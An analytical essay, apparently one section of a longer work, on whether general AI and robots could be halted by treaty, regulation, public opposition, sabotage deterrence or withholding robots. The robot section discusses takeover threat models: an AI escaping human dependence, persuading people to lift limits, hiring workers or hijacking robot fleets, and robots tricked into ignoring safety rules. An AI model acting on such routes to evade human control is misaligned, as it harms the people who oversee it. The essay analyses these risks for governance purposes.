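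Every year without an agreement also makes a halt harder to enforce, because there are more chips for governments to find and models are better at AI research. Scher and colleagues believe their design would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that later advances could weaken it. They want the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of making AI safe, which they think might take decades. There is a real chance that the limits would stop working before then.

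Scher and colleagues, who support the draft, write that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence, such as sharing information about where chips are. Talks between the US and China could be a beginning, but the two countries are a long way from allowing inspectors into each other's data centres.

Governments would then have to keep to the agreement. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, as long as it gave up its large chip clusters or destroyed them under supervision. A member that kept them could resume training almost immediately. Destroying all AI chips at the outset would remove that option, because a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. But everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues mention a compromise in which the United States and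 China each hold a switch that can permanently disable the other's chips. Governments that distrust each other might find this more reassuring than a promise, but they would have to be persuaded to install the switches.

General AI could still be 10-inevitable in Borretti's sense if governments are nearly certain not to agree on a treaty, even though a treaty could prevent it.

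## The case that they will be suppressed by regulation, public opposition or rivals

General AI or capable robots could be stopped even if governments fail to agree on a treaty, and people can predict this without wanting it. Regulators might add rules until development is no longer profitable. Workers and neighbours might block machines and data centres, or rival states might sabotage each other's projects.

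How much suppression counts against inevitability depends on whether it stops invention or only local use, whether it reaches every country that could build the technology, and how long it lasts. For example, a city's ban on driverless taxis only keeps them off its own streets, while a state's attack on a rival's data centre might prevent an invention.

### Rules that pile up

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger thinks a "regulatory ratchet" could plausibly stop AI as it stopped nuclear power in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, and the country built none between 1978 and 2023. Heninger suggests that someone who learned this in 1978 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, but other industries kept growing. His title compares two versions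 of a future without general AI, so it doesn't mean that such a future is more likely than one with it.

Steadily tightening regulation can stop a technology without banning it. Suppose a company could spend $6 billion on an AI system that would earn it $10 billion. If new rules raised the cost by 10% a year, the project would become unprofitable after six years, even if no single rule was enough to stop it. But if the earnings also grew by 10% a year, the project would stay profitable. To stop it, the rules would have to raise costs faster than AI gains in value. That was probably easier with nuclear power, because other plants could supply the same electricity.

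Heninger doubts the common expectation that researchers will respond to strict rules by moving abroad, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and these clusters are hard to build. They need educated people, capital, the rule of law, a prospect of profit and a culture that encourages new ideas. He argues that a cluster crushed by regulation typically does not just move to another country. Countries that flout international rules rarely attract clusters.

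He also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. The first builder has to find a design without knowing whether it will work or make money, while later builders can copy a working example and see its benefits. The difference is extreme for AI, because a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Regulators would have to restrain a few companies if they acted before anyone built general AI, but might have to find every copy if they acted a year afterwards.

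Nora Belrose worried that a long ban would require a global government. Matthew Barnett, who later wrote *The future of AI is already written* with two colleagues at Mechanize, thought it would probably require a worldwide police state. The fear is that research would move to lightly regulated places, and that better algorithms would eventually let people build general AI on a personal computer. Heninger answers that American law can reach people abroad, as it did when prosecutors tried the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved his business to the Bahamas. He also expects algorithms to improve much more slowly once money and talent leave AI. That fits the estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past gains came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger.

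China is a harder case for his argument about clusters, which assumes the industry would have to rebuild somewhere new, because China already has AI companies, researchers and data centres. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, American regulation alone would affect who builds general AI more than whether anyone does. To prevent it, the Chinese government would have to tighten its own rules too.

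In 2023, Heninger predicted that politicians would accept a slowdown because they couldn't tell AI's promised benefits from the hype that surrounds other technologies. His argument is less convincing now that software agents do a good deal of AI research.

Most of the historical pauses Heninger cites lasted about fifty years. Barnett has accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for that long, but thinks a pause of 1,000 years would need something more dramatic. Heninger replies that a police state wouldn't last 1,000 years either unless each generation persuaded the next to keep it. A fifty-year pause would show that general AI was not 10-inevitable, in Borretti's terms. But Heninger thinks effective bans take a concerted effort and don't happen by default. He therefore gives better reasons to think existing institutions could stop AI than to think they will.

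Regulators may find it easier to suppress robots than software, because robots can injure people in places that governments already regulate closely, such as roads and hospitals. But most rules on robots would limit where people use them, and engineers could keep improving them elsewhere.

### What unions have won and lost

In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, partly over automation. The following February their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a contract that runs until September 2030. The contract prohibits fully automated terminals and allows employers to introduce partly automated equipment only with job protections.

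The dockworkers won, but only against the use of existing machines at ports on the East and Gulf coasts. Los Angeles, Rotterdam and Qingdao all have automated terminals. When the contract expires, employers can ask for changes, and they will have a stronger case if automated ports elsewhere have become much cheaper to run.

Lorry drivers in California were less successful. The state's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Dockworkers could halt a large share of the country's trade by refusing to work, whereas the lorry drivers' union needed the governor's approval. A dock strike would be much less effective if machines did most of the work, so dockworkers have good reason to resist automation early.

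Neither dispute affected the development of general AI, because dockworkers and drivers can't withhold anything an AI company needs. They would have to act through elections, and politicians who share their fears don't always propose to stop the technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) analyses an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI and automation could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs within ten years. He called for a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care for everyone. The article criticises him for treating AI as a force from outside society, to which people can only adapt. By that December he was also calling for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would limit AI itself.

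### The pause in Texas

Data centres have given opponents of AI a local target. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026 in which one-third of Americans approved of the pace of data-centre construction. The article doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. The other two-thirds may include people with no opinion, and someone who wants slower construction doesn't necessarily want it to stop. The result is also weak evidence of what Americans think of general AI or robots.

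Politicians have still responded by restricting new data centres. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large ones. On 3 August Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit every data centre that wanted a connection before approving any more. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Developers had to disclose their finances, owners, expected power and water use, and plans for dealing with noise and traffic.

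The pause had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the pause could delay about 300 large projects but exempted sites with their own power plants and sites of 25 to 75 megawatts. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) added that the order might not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region.

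A 75-megawatt site is still large enough to train a powerful model. It can run 50,000 H100 chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. The draft treaty would forbid a run a hundredth of that size. Abbott was trying to protect the grid, so he had no reason to set a limit that would hold back AI.

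On 21 September he also stopped environmental permits for data centres, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state was issuing them again by 16 November. By 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Meanwhile ERCOT had sorted the requests and conditionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. Those projects would draw power equal to more than 70% of the state's record demand. ERCOT excluded another 373, but many of those may never have been serious. The utility regulator's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

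Regulators in Texas also proposed a standard contract under which data centres and other large users would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid. Heninger's ratchet could begin with rules like this. But so far Texas seems to want data centres, provided they cover their own costs, and Abbott's letter praised the state's "national leadership in technological innovation and investment". Much of the opposition is about electricity, water and pollution, which a developer can address by building power plants and recycling water, but people who object to AI itself would be harder to satisfy.

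### A war over godlike machines

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected opposition to AI to lead to a world war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he forecast that later this century people would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. He called the builders Cosmists, because they would see building artilects as a cosmic duty. Their opponents, the Terrans, would want humans to remain the dominant species. As machines improved, the Terrans would conclude that they had to strike before the machines became too powerful to defeat, and the Cosmists would prepare to fight back. De Garis thought that such a war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, would kill billions of people.

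Hugo de Garis explains why the two sides might fight over building artilects, his term for machines far more intelligent than humans, but not why the Terrans, who oppose building them, would win. Even if the Terrans won, they would have to control research in every capable country for generations to prevent artilects for good. A war that wrecked the chip industry might delay such machines for decades, even if no one planned the delay.

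His forecast also depends on AI improving slowly enough for mass movements to form and arm themselves, yet visibly enough to frighten people. If companies reached superintelligence within a few years, the Terrans might not have time to organise. The disputes in Texas and at the ports are about bills, water and wages, so they are little evidence of the division he predicted. They show, however, that people will organise against machines that affect them directly.

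### Sabotage as deterrence

States could have a similar reason to strike early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

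A country that alone had superintelligence might design weapons that could defeat other countries' nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the system, which could harm everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this threat with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than with nuclear retaliation, because it is a threat to attack first.

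*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that sabotage might become the default even if nobody adopted it as a policy. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. States do attack programmes they fear, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so sabotage may only delay a determined government.

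AI projects are currently vulnerable to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the supply chain for chips is fragile. Rivals can exploit these weaknesses without anyone's consent, so they can threaten projects even in countries that would never sign a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want to deter only what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement. They agree that a threat to attack anyone who built "AGI" would be too vague to work. A country could therefore build general AI and fill its factories with robots without starting an intelligence recursion, as long as people kept directing its AI research.

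The standoff is also meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, not prevent it for decades, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope for "some years" in which states can set up better ways to check on each other. So even if deterrence works as they intend, it would count against the claim that superintelligence is 5-inevitable but not the claim that it is 50-inevitable.

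### Whether the threat would work

*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, which also wrote the draft treaty, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and those deterring it must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. They must also have a credible ability and a credible will to carry out their threat. The threatened loss must exceed what the rival could gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

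Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of attack would stop a country from building superintelligence. They argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be.

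The reply works better for attacks on a power grid than for AI research, because everyone notices a blackout, while a company could gradually reduce human direction of its AI research. Outsiders can't properly check how far Anthropic has automated its research, even though the company cooperated with METR. A foreign intelligence service would have a harder task, because the laboratory would be trying to deceive it.

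Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. Senior American officials said that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A state may miss a breakthrough like that and act too late, or misread a cloud-computing project and attack for no reason.

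False alarms could be common even if intelligence services are good at their job. Suppose they watch 100 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If they detect a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an innocent project for one 5% of the time, there would be five or six false alarms for every true one on average. Agreed inspections would reduce the error rate, but they require some cooperation between rivals, which deterrence is supposed to work without.

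How much time rivals would have is also uncertain. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it.

A government that detected a real bid for dominance might still not dare to attack. The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney note, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts that the threat of such an attack is credible or would deter progress, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead.

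Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a different problem. A country that gives up its programme loses the programme, which is also what it loses if a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. Let V be the value of success, L the extra loss the country suffers if rivals sabotage its attempt, and q the chance that they succeed. The attempt is worth making if (1 − q)V > qL, so rivals can deter it only if

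q > V/(V + L).

If L is a tenth of V, the sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time. If L equals V, 50% is enough. A threat of wider war would raise L, but it would also be more dangerous for the attacker to carry out and therefore less believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a government that went ahead. That government would have to spend money and effort protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. These effects would delay the government's research, but they fall short of the suppression that Hendrycks and Khoja set out to explain.

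Protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as an escalation. A government that feared attack would be tempted to harden its projects anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends resilience for the United States, partly to avoid disrupting its own technological progress. If governments followed this advice, rivals would be less able to suppress general AI by force.

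The critics' argument that sabotage won't reliably prevent superintelligence is the stronger one, but they have not shown that states won't try it. A clumsy attack could delay AI considerably and also start a war.

### When development moves elsewhere

People who doubt predictions of suppression usually reply that blocking development in one place moves it to another. This is clearly true of data centres. A developer who can't get a grid connection in Texas can build in another state or install gas turbines, and customers will hardly notice because data travels by cable.

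If pauses affected 30% of the computing power that companies plan to build, and the companies moved 80% of that elsewhere, the planned total would fall by only 6%. If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, as it has in the largest training runs, companies would make up a 6% loss in about two weeks and a 50% loss in about five months.

Suppression would matter far more if it slowed growth year after year. If annual growth fell from fivefold to twofold, companies would need more than four and a half years to achieve what would otherwise take two. Local pauses could have this effect if they spread, because each new one leaves developers fewer places to build. Communities that still accept data centres could then demand more in return.

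If Heninger is right about clusters, researchers are harder to move than data centers, so rules that make it unprofitable to develop general AI in California would probably do more to prevent its invention than rules that keep servers out of a Texas county. The California rules would still not stop development in China. Robot makers can avoid restrictions more easily, because they can test their machines in a permissive country and sell them wherever the law allows.

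Moving abroad offers less protection from sabotage, since an attacker can cross borders. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training at another site. Destroying a single building may delay the work only for as long as it takes to transfer it, so holding back a large country for years would probably take repeated attacks on many sites.

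## The case for allowing advanced AI but withholding robots

Some people who fear advanced AI would let companies build it, as long as it can't act through capable robots. They hope to keep most of its potential benefits for science, medicine and office work while people go on doing the physical work. Robots are still too clumsy to take over that work, so for now no law is needed to prevent it. But robots are improving, so a government that wanted to keep the two technologies apart would eventually have to do so deliberately.

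### Why AI needs people

AI still depends on people to operate power stations, repair cables, make chips and replace servers. As long as machines can't do these jobs, an AI that wiped out humanity would soon stop working, and workers could shut down a dangerous one by refusing to maintain it. Supporters of withholding robots want to preserve this dependence even after it becomes possible to build self-sufficient AI.

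Timothy B. Lee, who expects people to remain necessary for decades, discussed the idea with readers in the comments on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He thought people should keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure instead of trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. One reader suggested banning any robot dexterous enough to fix power lines or replace servers, arguing that this would also protect jobs and that governments would find human-sized robots easier to regulate than software.

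Robots would probably be easier to regulate than AI models. Each robot needs its own motors, gears, sensors and batteries, so a thief can't copy one as he could an AI model. A factory that makes robots by the thousand also needs suppliers, lorries and staff, which inspectors can trace. If governments stopped production, the number of robots in use would fall each year as they wore out, whereas a copied model lasts as long as somebody keeps the file.

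It is less clear that dependence would give people control. Workers would have to notice the danger and agree to stop, even though their employers were paying them to continue and hospitals and banks relied on the AI. The AI might also persuade people to lift the restriction, perhaps by correctly arguing that robots could save lives. Another reader doubted that people were a safe barrier, because an industry already persuades many of them to act on falsehoods. Relying on human workers therefore protects people well against an AI that would kill everyone at once, but much less against one that gained influence slowly and paid its workers well.

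### Butler's red line

In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross* (2025), Christopher Butler calls for an international treaty to keep AI out of machines altogether. He was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, a race between countries leads to machines that no longer need people and exterminate them. Butler thinks this ending depends on robots, and that governments can prevent the robots even if the software keeps improving.

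His treaty would forbid AI from having robot bodies or operating aircraft, ships or ground vehicles. It would also keep AI out of electricity grids, water systems, air traffic control, satellites, communications and nuclear facilities. He thinks even the fixed arms in car factories could be dangerous if people don't fully control them.

The length of this list weakens the idea that robots are the dividing line. An AI that ran the electricity grid could black out a city without using robots, which is presumably why Butler includes the grid. A government that withheld only robot bodies from AI would still let it control some of the most powerful machines in the country.

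Adopting the whole list would require large sacrifices. Butler grants that self-driving cars may appear safer than human drivers, but objects that a superintelligence controlling them would have a hostile fleet. If the cars really are safer, removing them to guard against a system that doesn't exist yet would cause more deaths now. Butler is also not entirely consistent here, since he says that AI must not operate ground vehicles but asks for new regulation of civilian ones.

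He also doesn't say what counts as AI. Factories have used programmed arms for decades, and airliners have autopilots. If the treaty covered all such software, it would shut down much of modern industry. If it covered only machines run by advanced AI, inspectors would have to examine the software in each machine, and the main attraction of regulating robots was avoiding such inspections.

### What RAND would restrict

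In the RAND Corporation paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) look for rules that a government might actually adopt. Their main fear is that if millions of robots shared a security flaw, an enemy state or an AI beyond human control might hijack many of them at once. They leave out robots that a hostile country builds for its own army.

Supporters of this approach worry most about robots that move around easily, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run a general AI on board. A robot that lacks one of these features is less useful to a hijacker. For instance, a robot without hands can't use most tools, and one with only a small computer can't run a large model by itself.

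Vermeer and colleagues would ban armed robots of this kind from all civilian use. They would keep even simple robots out of a few places, such as military command centres, where the risk of spying outweighs the labour saved. Governments might also ban fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials. For most other robots, Vermeer and colleagues would adjust the rules to the setting, with little regulation for a vacuum cleaner in a living room and much more for a capable machine near vulnerable people.

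They also list example policies for mobile robots. One would prohibit general AI in the software that controls a robot, car or drone, and require a narrow program designed for the machine's task instead. A general AI could help create that program, but only with a person's authorisation and supervision. Other policies would limit a robot's speed and strength, block wireless signals from anyone except an authorised controller, and allow software updates only while the robot is plugged in at an approved station.

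The rule about narrow programs would be hard to apply because the vision-language-action models that now control many robots usually begin as general models. A regulator would have to decide how much general ability a controller may keep, and robots become more useful as their controllers keep more of it.

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, "no regrets" options, meaning restrictions worth having whatever happens. The abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. A home-care robot that can lift someone out of bed and open a medicine bottle has the strength and dexterity to hurt that person. Engineers could weaken its grip, but it might then fail to open the bottle.

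They expect bans to be difficult to enforce as well. Governments would first have to agree that the danger justified the cost. Malicious builders would ignore the rules, and some honest ones would design machines that met the wording of a ban but defeated its purpose. There may also be too many robots to inspect. They therefore recommend that makers include only the abilities a job requires and justify any others, which cybersecurity specialists call the principle of least functionality. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do far less damage than a hijacked humanoid.

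These proposals would make robots safer, but most of them would not keep AI dependent on human labour. The paper treats highly capable robots as inevitable, without giving a date or much of an argument, and recommends that the United States defend its robot industry against China's. Someone who wants to withhold robots can still use the paper's proposed rules, but has to reject its assumption that such robots are inevitable.

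### Who makes the robots

China is already making humanoid robots in large numbers. According to Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper, Chinese companies produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an official at the industry ministry expected the total for the year to exceed 100,000. Reaching 100,000 would require making about 60,000 in the second half, 50% more than in the first. The figures don't show what the robots can do, since a machine that greets shoppers counts the same as one that works in a factory.

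Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) names Tesla as an American competitor to Unitree and Agibot, Chinese robot makers that were preparing to go public. But the American industry relies heavily on Chinese parts, and Tesla uses many of them in its Optimus robot. The most important parts are actuators, which combine a motor with gears and sensors to move the joints. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a set of actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average from other countries.

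The extra $36,000 could decide whether a robot is worth buying. If the robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, the more expensive parts add $6 an hour to its cost. That alone exceeds the limit in the earlier example of a cleaner with good equipment, where a robot had to cost less than $5.50 an hour in total to be cheaper. If the robot worked 6,000 hours a year, the parts would add only $2 an hour.

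China could slow robot production in other countries by withholding parts, but it probably couldn't stop it, because other countries already make actuators and could make more. Only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A treaty to limit robots would therefore need to monitor many more factories than a treaty to limit AI chips.

### What existing rules cover

Governments adopted or proposed several restrictions on robots in 2026. Each applies to particular uses, buyers or suppliers, and none bans autonomous robots altogether.

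| Measure | Status | What it restricts | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's ethics standard for humanoids | Proposed in December 2026 | How robots treat their users | Making and selling autonomous humanoids |
| China's export licences | In force from 29 December 2026 | Foreign buyers of certain legged robots, parts and technologies | Sales within China and most two-legged robots |
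| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) listing | Since 28 July 2026 | Foreign suppliers of new mobile robots | American-made robots and models already approved |
| American Security Robotics Act | Proposed in March 2026 | Federal agencies that want robots from adversary countries | Private buyers |
| Massachusetts bill H.5444 | Passed by the House, in a Senate committee at the end of August 2026 | Arming robots or using them to threaten people | Unarmed autonomous robots |

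The proposed Chinese ethics standard would limit emotional companionship from humanoid robots. According to Global Times, a humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it was switched on, and users would have to confirm any intimate contact in advance. TechRadar's *China proposes limits on 'excessive emotional companionship' for robots* notes that China applied similar rules to AI companions in July. Each robot would also carry a unique, unalterable identifier, which could help a government that later wanted to limit the number of robots.

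China's export licences are about military use. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists criteria such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with batteries, reaching 20 kilometres an hour or jumping 60 centimetres. Exporters will also need licences for joints that are light for their strength and can exert more than 200 newton-metres, enough to hold about 20 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm. The controls also cover software for simulating and training legged robots and technology for dexterous hands.

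It is unclear how many robots the controls will affect. The newspaper reports that a robot needs to meet only one of the criteria to be controlled, and that radio communication is one of them, which would seem to cover nearly every modern legged robot. But Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma as saying that many of Unitree's small four-legged models are unlikely to be affected. Two-legged robots are exempt unless somebody could reassemble them into a controlled type. The commerce ministry also says it will approve applications that meet its requirements, so the controls let China choose its customers without limiting what its factories may make.

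In the United States, the FCC's rule has the widest reach. It denies new models of foreign-made mobile robots the authorisation that companies need to import or sell them. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the rule applies even to robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, but excludes cars, drones, surgical robots and fixed industrial arms. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) says that American-made parts must account for more than 65% of a robot's component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. A humanoid that Tesla assembled in Texas could therefore count as foreign if it had too many Chinese parts.

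The FCC acted partly because of security failures. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that one researcher reached cameras and microphones on thousands of household robots, and that others found flaws that let them take control of several Unitree models. These cases support RAND's concern about hijacking. But the rule doesn't affect robots people already own, and companies can keep selling approved models. It would also allow an American-made robot with a similar flaw.

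The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies from buying or operating robots from adversary countries. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* adds that agencies couldn't avoid the ban by using contractors or grants, and that the ban would begin a year after the bill became law. A separate House bill, the GUARD Act, also targets foreign suppliers. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports that Michael Robbins, the head of a robotics trade group, urged Congress at a July hearing to act quickly because, he said, China was repeating the strategy it had used to dominate the drone market. He and the bill's supporters want American companies to make the robots instead.

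The Massachusetts bill comes closest to a general rule because it applies regardless of who made the robot. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, anyone who knowingly made, sold or operated an armed robot would face two and a half to five years in state prison or a shorter term in a local jail. The armed forces and their contractors would be exempt, and police could use armed robots for purposes such as bomb disposal. The bill treats remotely steered and autonomous machines the same, so it would not discourage autonomy.

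The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed the bill on 20 May with one vote against. It went to the Senate's budget committee the next day and was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026), although the formal session was due to finish on 31 July. Robot makers have supported the bill. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and others pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots, according to an article by the law firm Mintz on Mondaq (2026). The state's politicians seem to want more robots, as long as they are unarmed. In July the Senate also put forward an economic development bill with $25 million for robotics research, according to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

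Older laws don't separate AI from robots either. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, examined policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain and found that rules for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles fit poorly with machines that act autonomously and keep learning, because a machine that passes a test may later behave differently. They recommend mandatory testing, certification and clearer liability, all of which assume that AI-controlled robots will exist.

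### How far AI already acts through machines

Completely separating AI from physical work would require people to give up technology they already use. AI steers cars and drones. Warehouse software decides which goods workers pack and where parcels go, and in some automated laboratories, software chooses experiments for machines to carry out. A ban on humanoid robots would not stop any of these uses.

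It would also be hard to keep a general model away from robots built for other purposes. If a robot accepts commands over a network, any program with access can send them. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that people can trick robots run by language models into ignoring their safety rules, as they can with chatbots. And if Anthropic's claims about Claude Fable 5.2 are accurate, a company can improve a general model's control of robots without making any robots.

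Even without robots, software can pay people to do things. A reader who debated Lee on Understanding AI pointed out that an AI, like anyone else, could earn money at a remote job and hire people in cities it would never visit. A rule against AI spending money would face intense pressure from businesses. Lee answered that even an AI with a trillion dollars would struggle to build an army in secret, because large factories need permits and workers would report their suspicions to the authorities. His answer is persuasive about armies, but less so about small, ordinary jobs that nobody would have reason to suspect.

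If the aim of withholding robots is to prevent AI from causing any physical harm, it has already failed, since cars, drones and hired people give AI other ways to act. If the aim is to keep AI dependent on people, these examples matter much less. A self-driving car can't repair an electrical transformer, and an AI that pays a million people to run chip plants still depends on them.

Specialised machines are a more serious threat to that second aim. One robot might inspect pipes and another change filters, until a power station needed hardly any staff even though no single robot could do most of the work. Restricting general-purpose robots would keep AI dependent on the people who did the remaining jobs, but there could eventually be quite few of them.

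### Three possible designs

A government that wanted to withhold robots could ban general-purpose ones, cap their number or forbid controlling them over a network, and each measure would prevent something different.

| Design | What it would prevent | What it would leave open | Main cost | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on general-purpose robots | One kind of machine replacing human hands in most jobs | Fleets of specialised machines | Loss of robots for care, housework and varied dangerous work | Factories and the abilities of robots on sale |
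| Cap on numbers | Enough robots to run the whole AI supply chain | Harm by individual robots | Scarce, expensive robots | Factories and a register of robots |
| Bar on network control | Control of many robots from a distance | General AI running inside the robot | Operators at every site | Hidden radios and software updates |

A ban on general-purpose robots would do the most to preserve the need for human manual labor. It could forbid civilian robots that can move around freely and handle a wide range of objects, whatever software they run. Inspectors could test a robot by counting how many unfamiliar household tasks it completed. But a maker could sell a clumsy robot and improve it later with a software update, so the law would need to limit the physical design of the hands, for example by the number of joints in the fingers.

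Withholding robots would mean giving up a lot if they became good at care work or could replace people in mines and fires. The reader who favoured restricting dexterity accepted that the economic cost would be huge, but thought the safety might be worth it. Another reader replied that making AI share human goals would be cheaper, but admitted nobody was sure how to do it. A ban would cost least if governments adopted it now, since nobody can yet buy a robot that does most physical work, but that also makes it hard to persuade people that a ban is needed.

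A cap on the number of robots would allow the most valuable uses, because governments could auction permits to whoever needed robots most. To set the cap, they would need to know how many robots could run the AI supply chain. Ajeya Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. A robot that worked 140 hours a week at human speed could replace three or four people who each worked 40, so the work of ten million people would take about three million robots. By that estimate, a worldwide cap of one million would keep AI dependent on people.

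The estimate could easily be wrong, because faster robots would do more work and better-designed factories would need less work from them. If each robot became twice as productive, a million would do the work of two million, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap, much as they would with a limit on AI training. Specialised machines would also have to count towards the cap, or companies would buy more of those instead.

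A team of 250 inspectors could check a million registered robots every year if each inspector checked 20 a day for 200 days. They could also check a random sample. If 1% of the robots broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Unregistered robots are a harder problem, because inspectors can't sample machines they don't know exist. They would have to monitor the factories that make actuators and compare the number sold with the number of robots declared.

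The cheapest design would be a robot that can't be controlled over a network. One reader on Understanding AI proposed that repair robots should obey only an operator on site, who might control up to ten of them. With ten robots, an operator paid $20 an hour would add $2 an hour to the cost of each. Companies could also no longer help a stuck robot remotely, as some do now. In return, nobody could take over every robot of one make from a computer abroad.

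But another reader objected that inspectors can see whether a robot has dexterous hands but can't easily tell whether it has a wireless connection. The connection wouldn't have to be fast, because a robot with its own controller could work out the movements from a short instruction. "Pick up the cup" is 15 characters, or 120 bits. If the robot sent back one 20-kilobyte photograph every second, the link would carry about 160 kilobits a second, less than the 200 kilobits a second at which the FCC's definition starts to cover a device. A rule against network control would therefore need a much lower threshold, or would have to cover connections of any speed.

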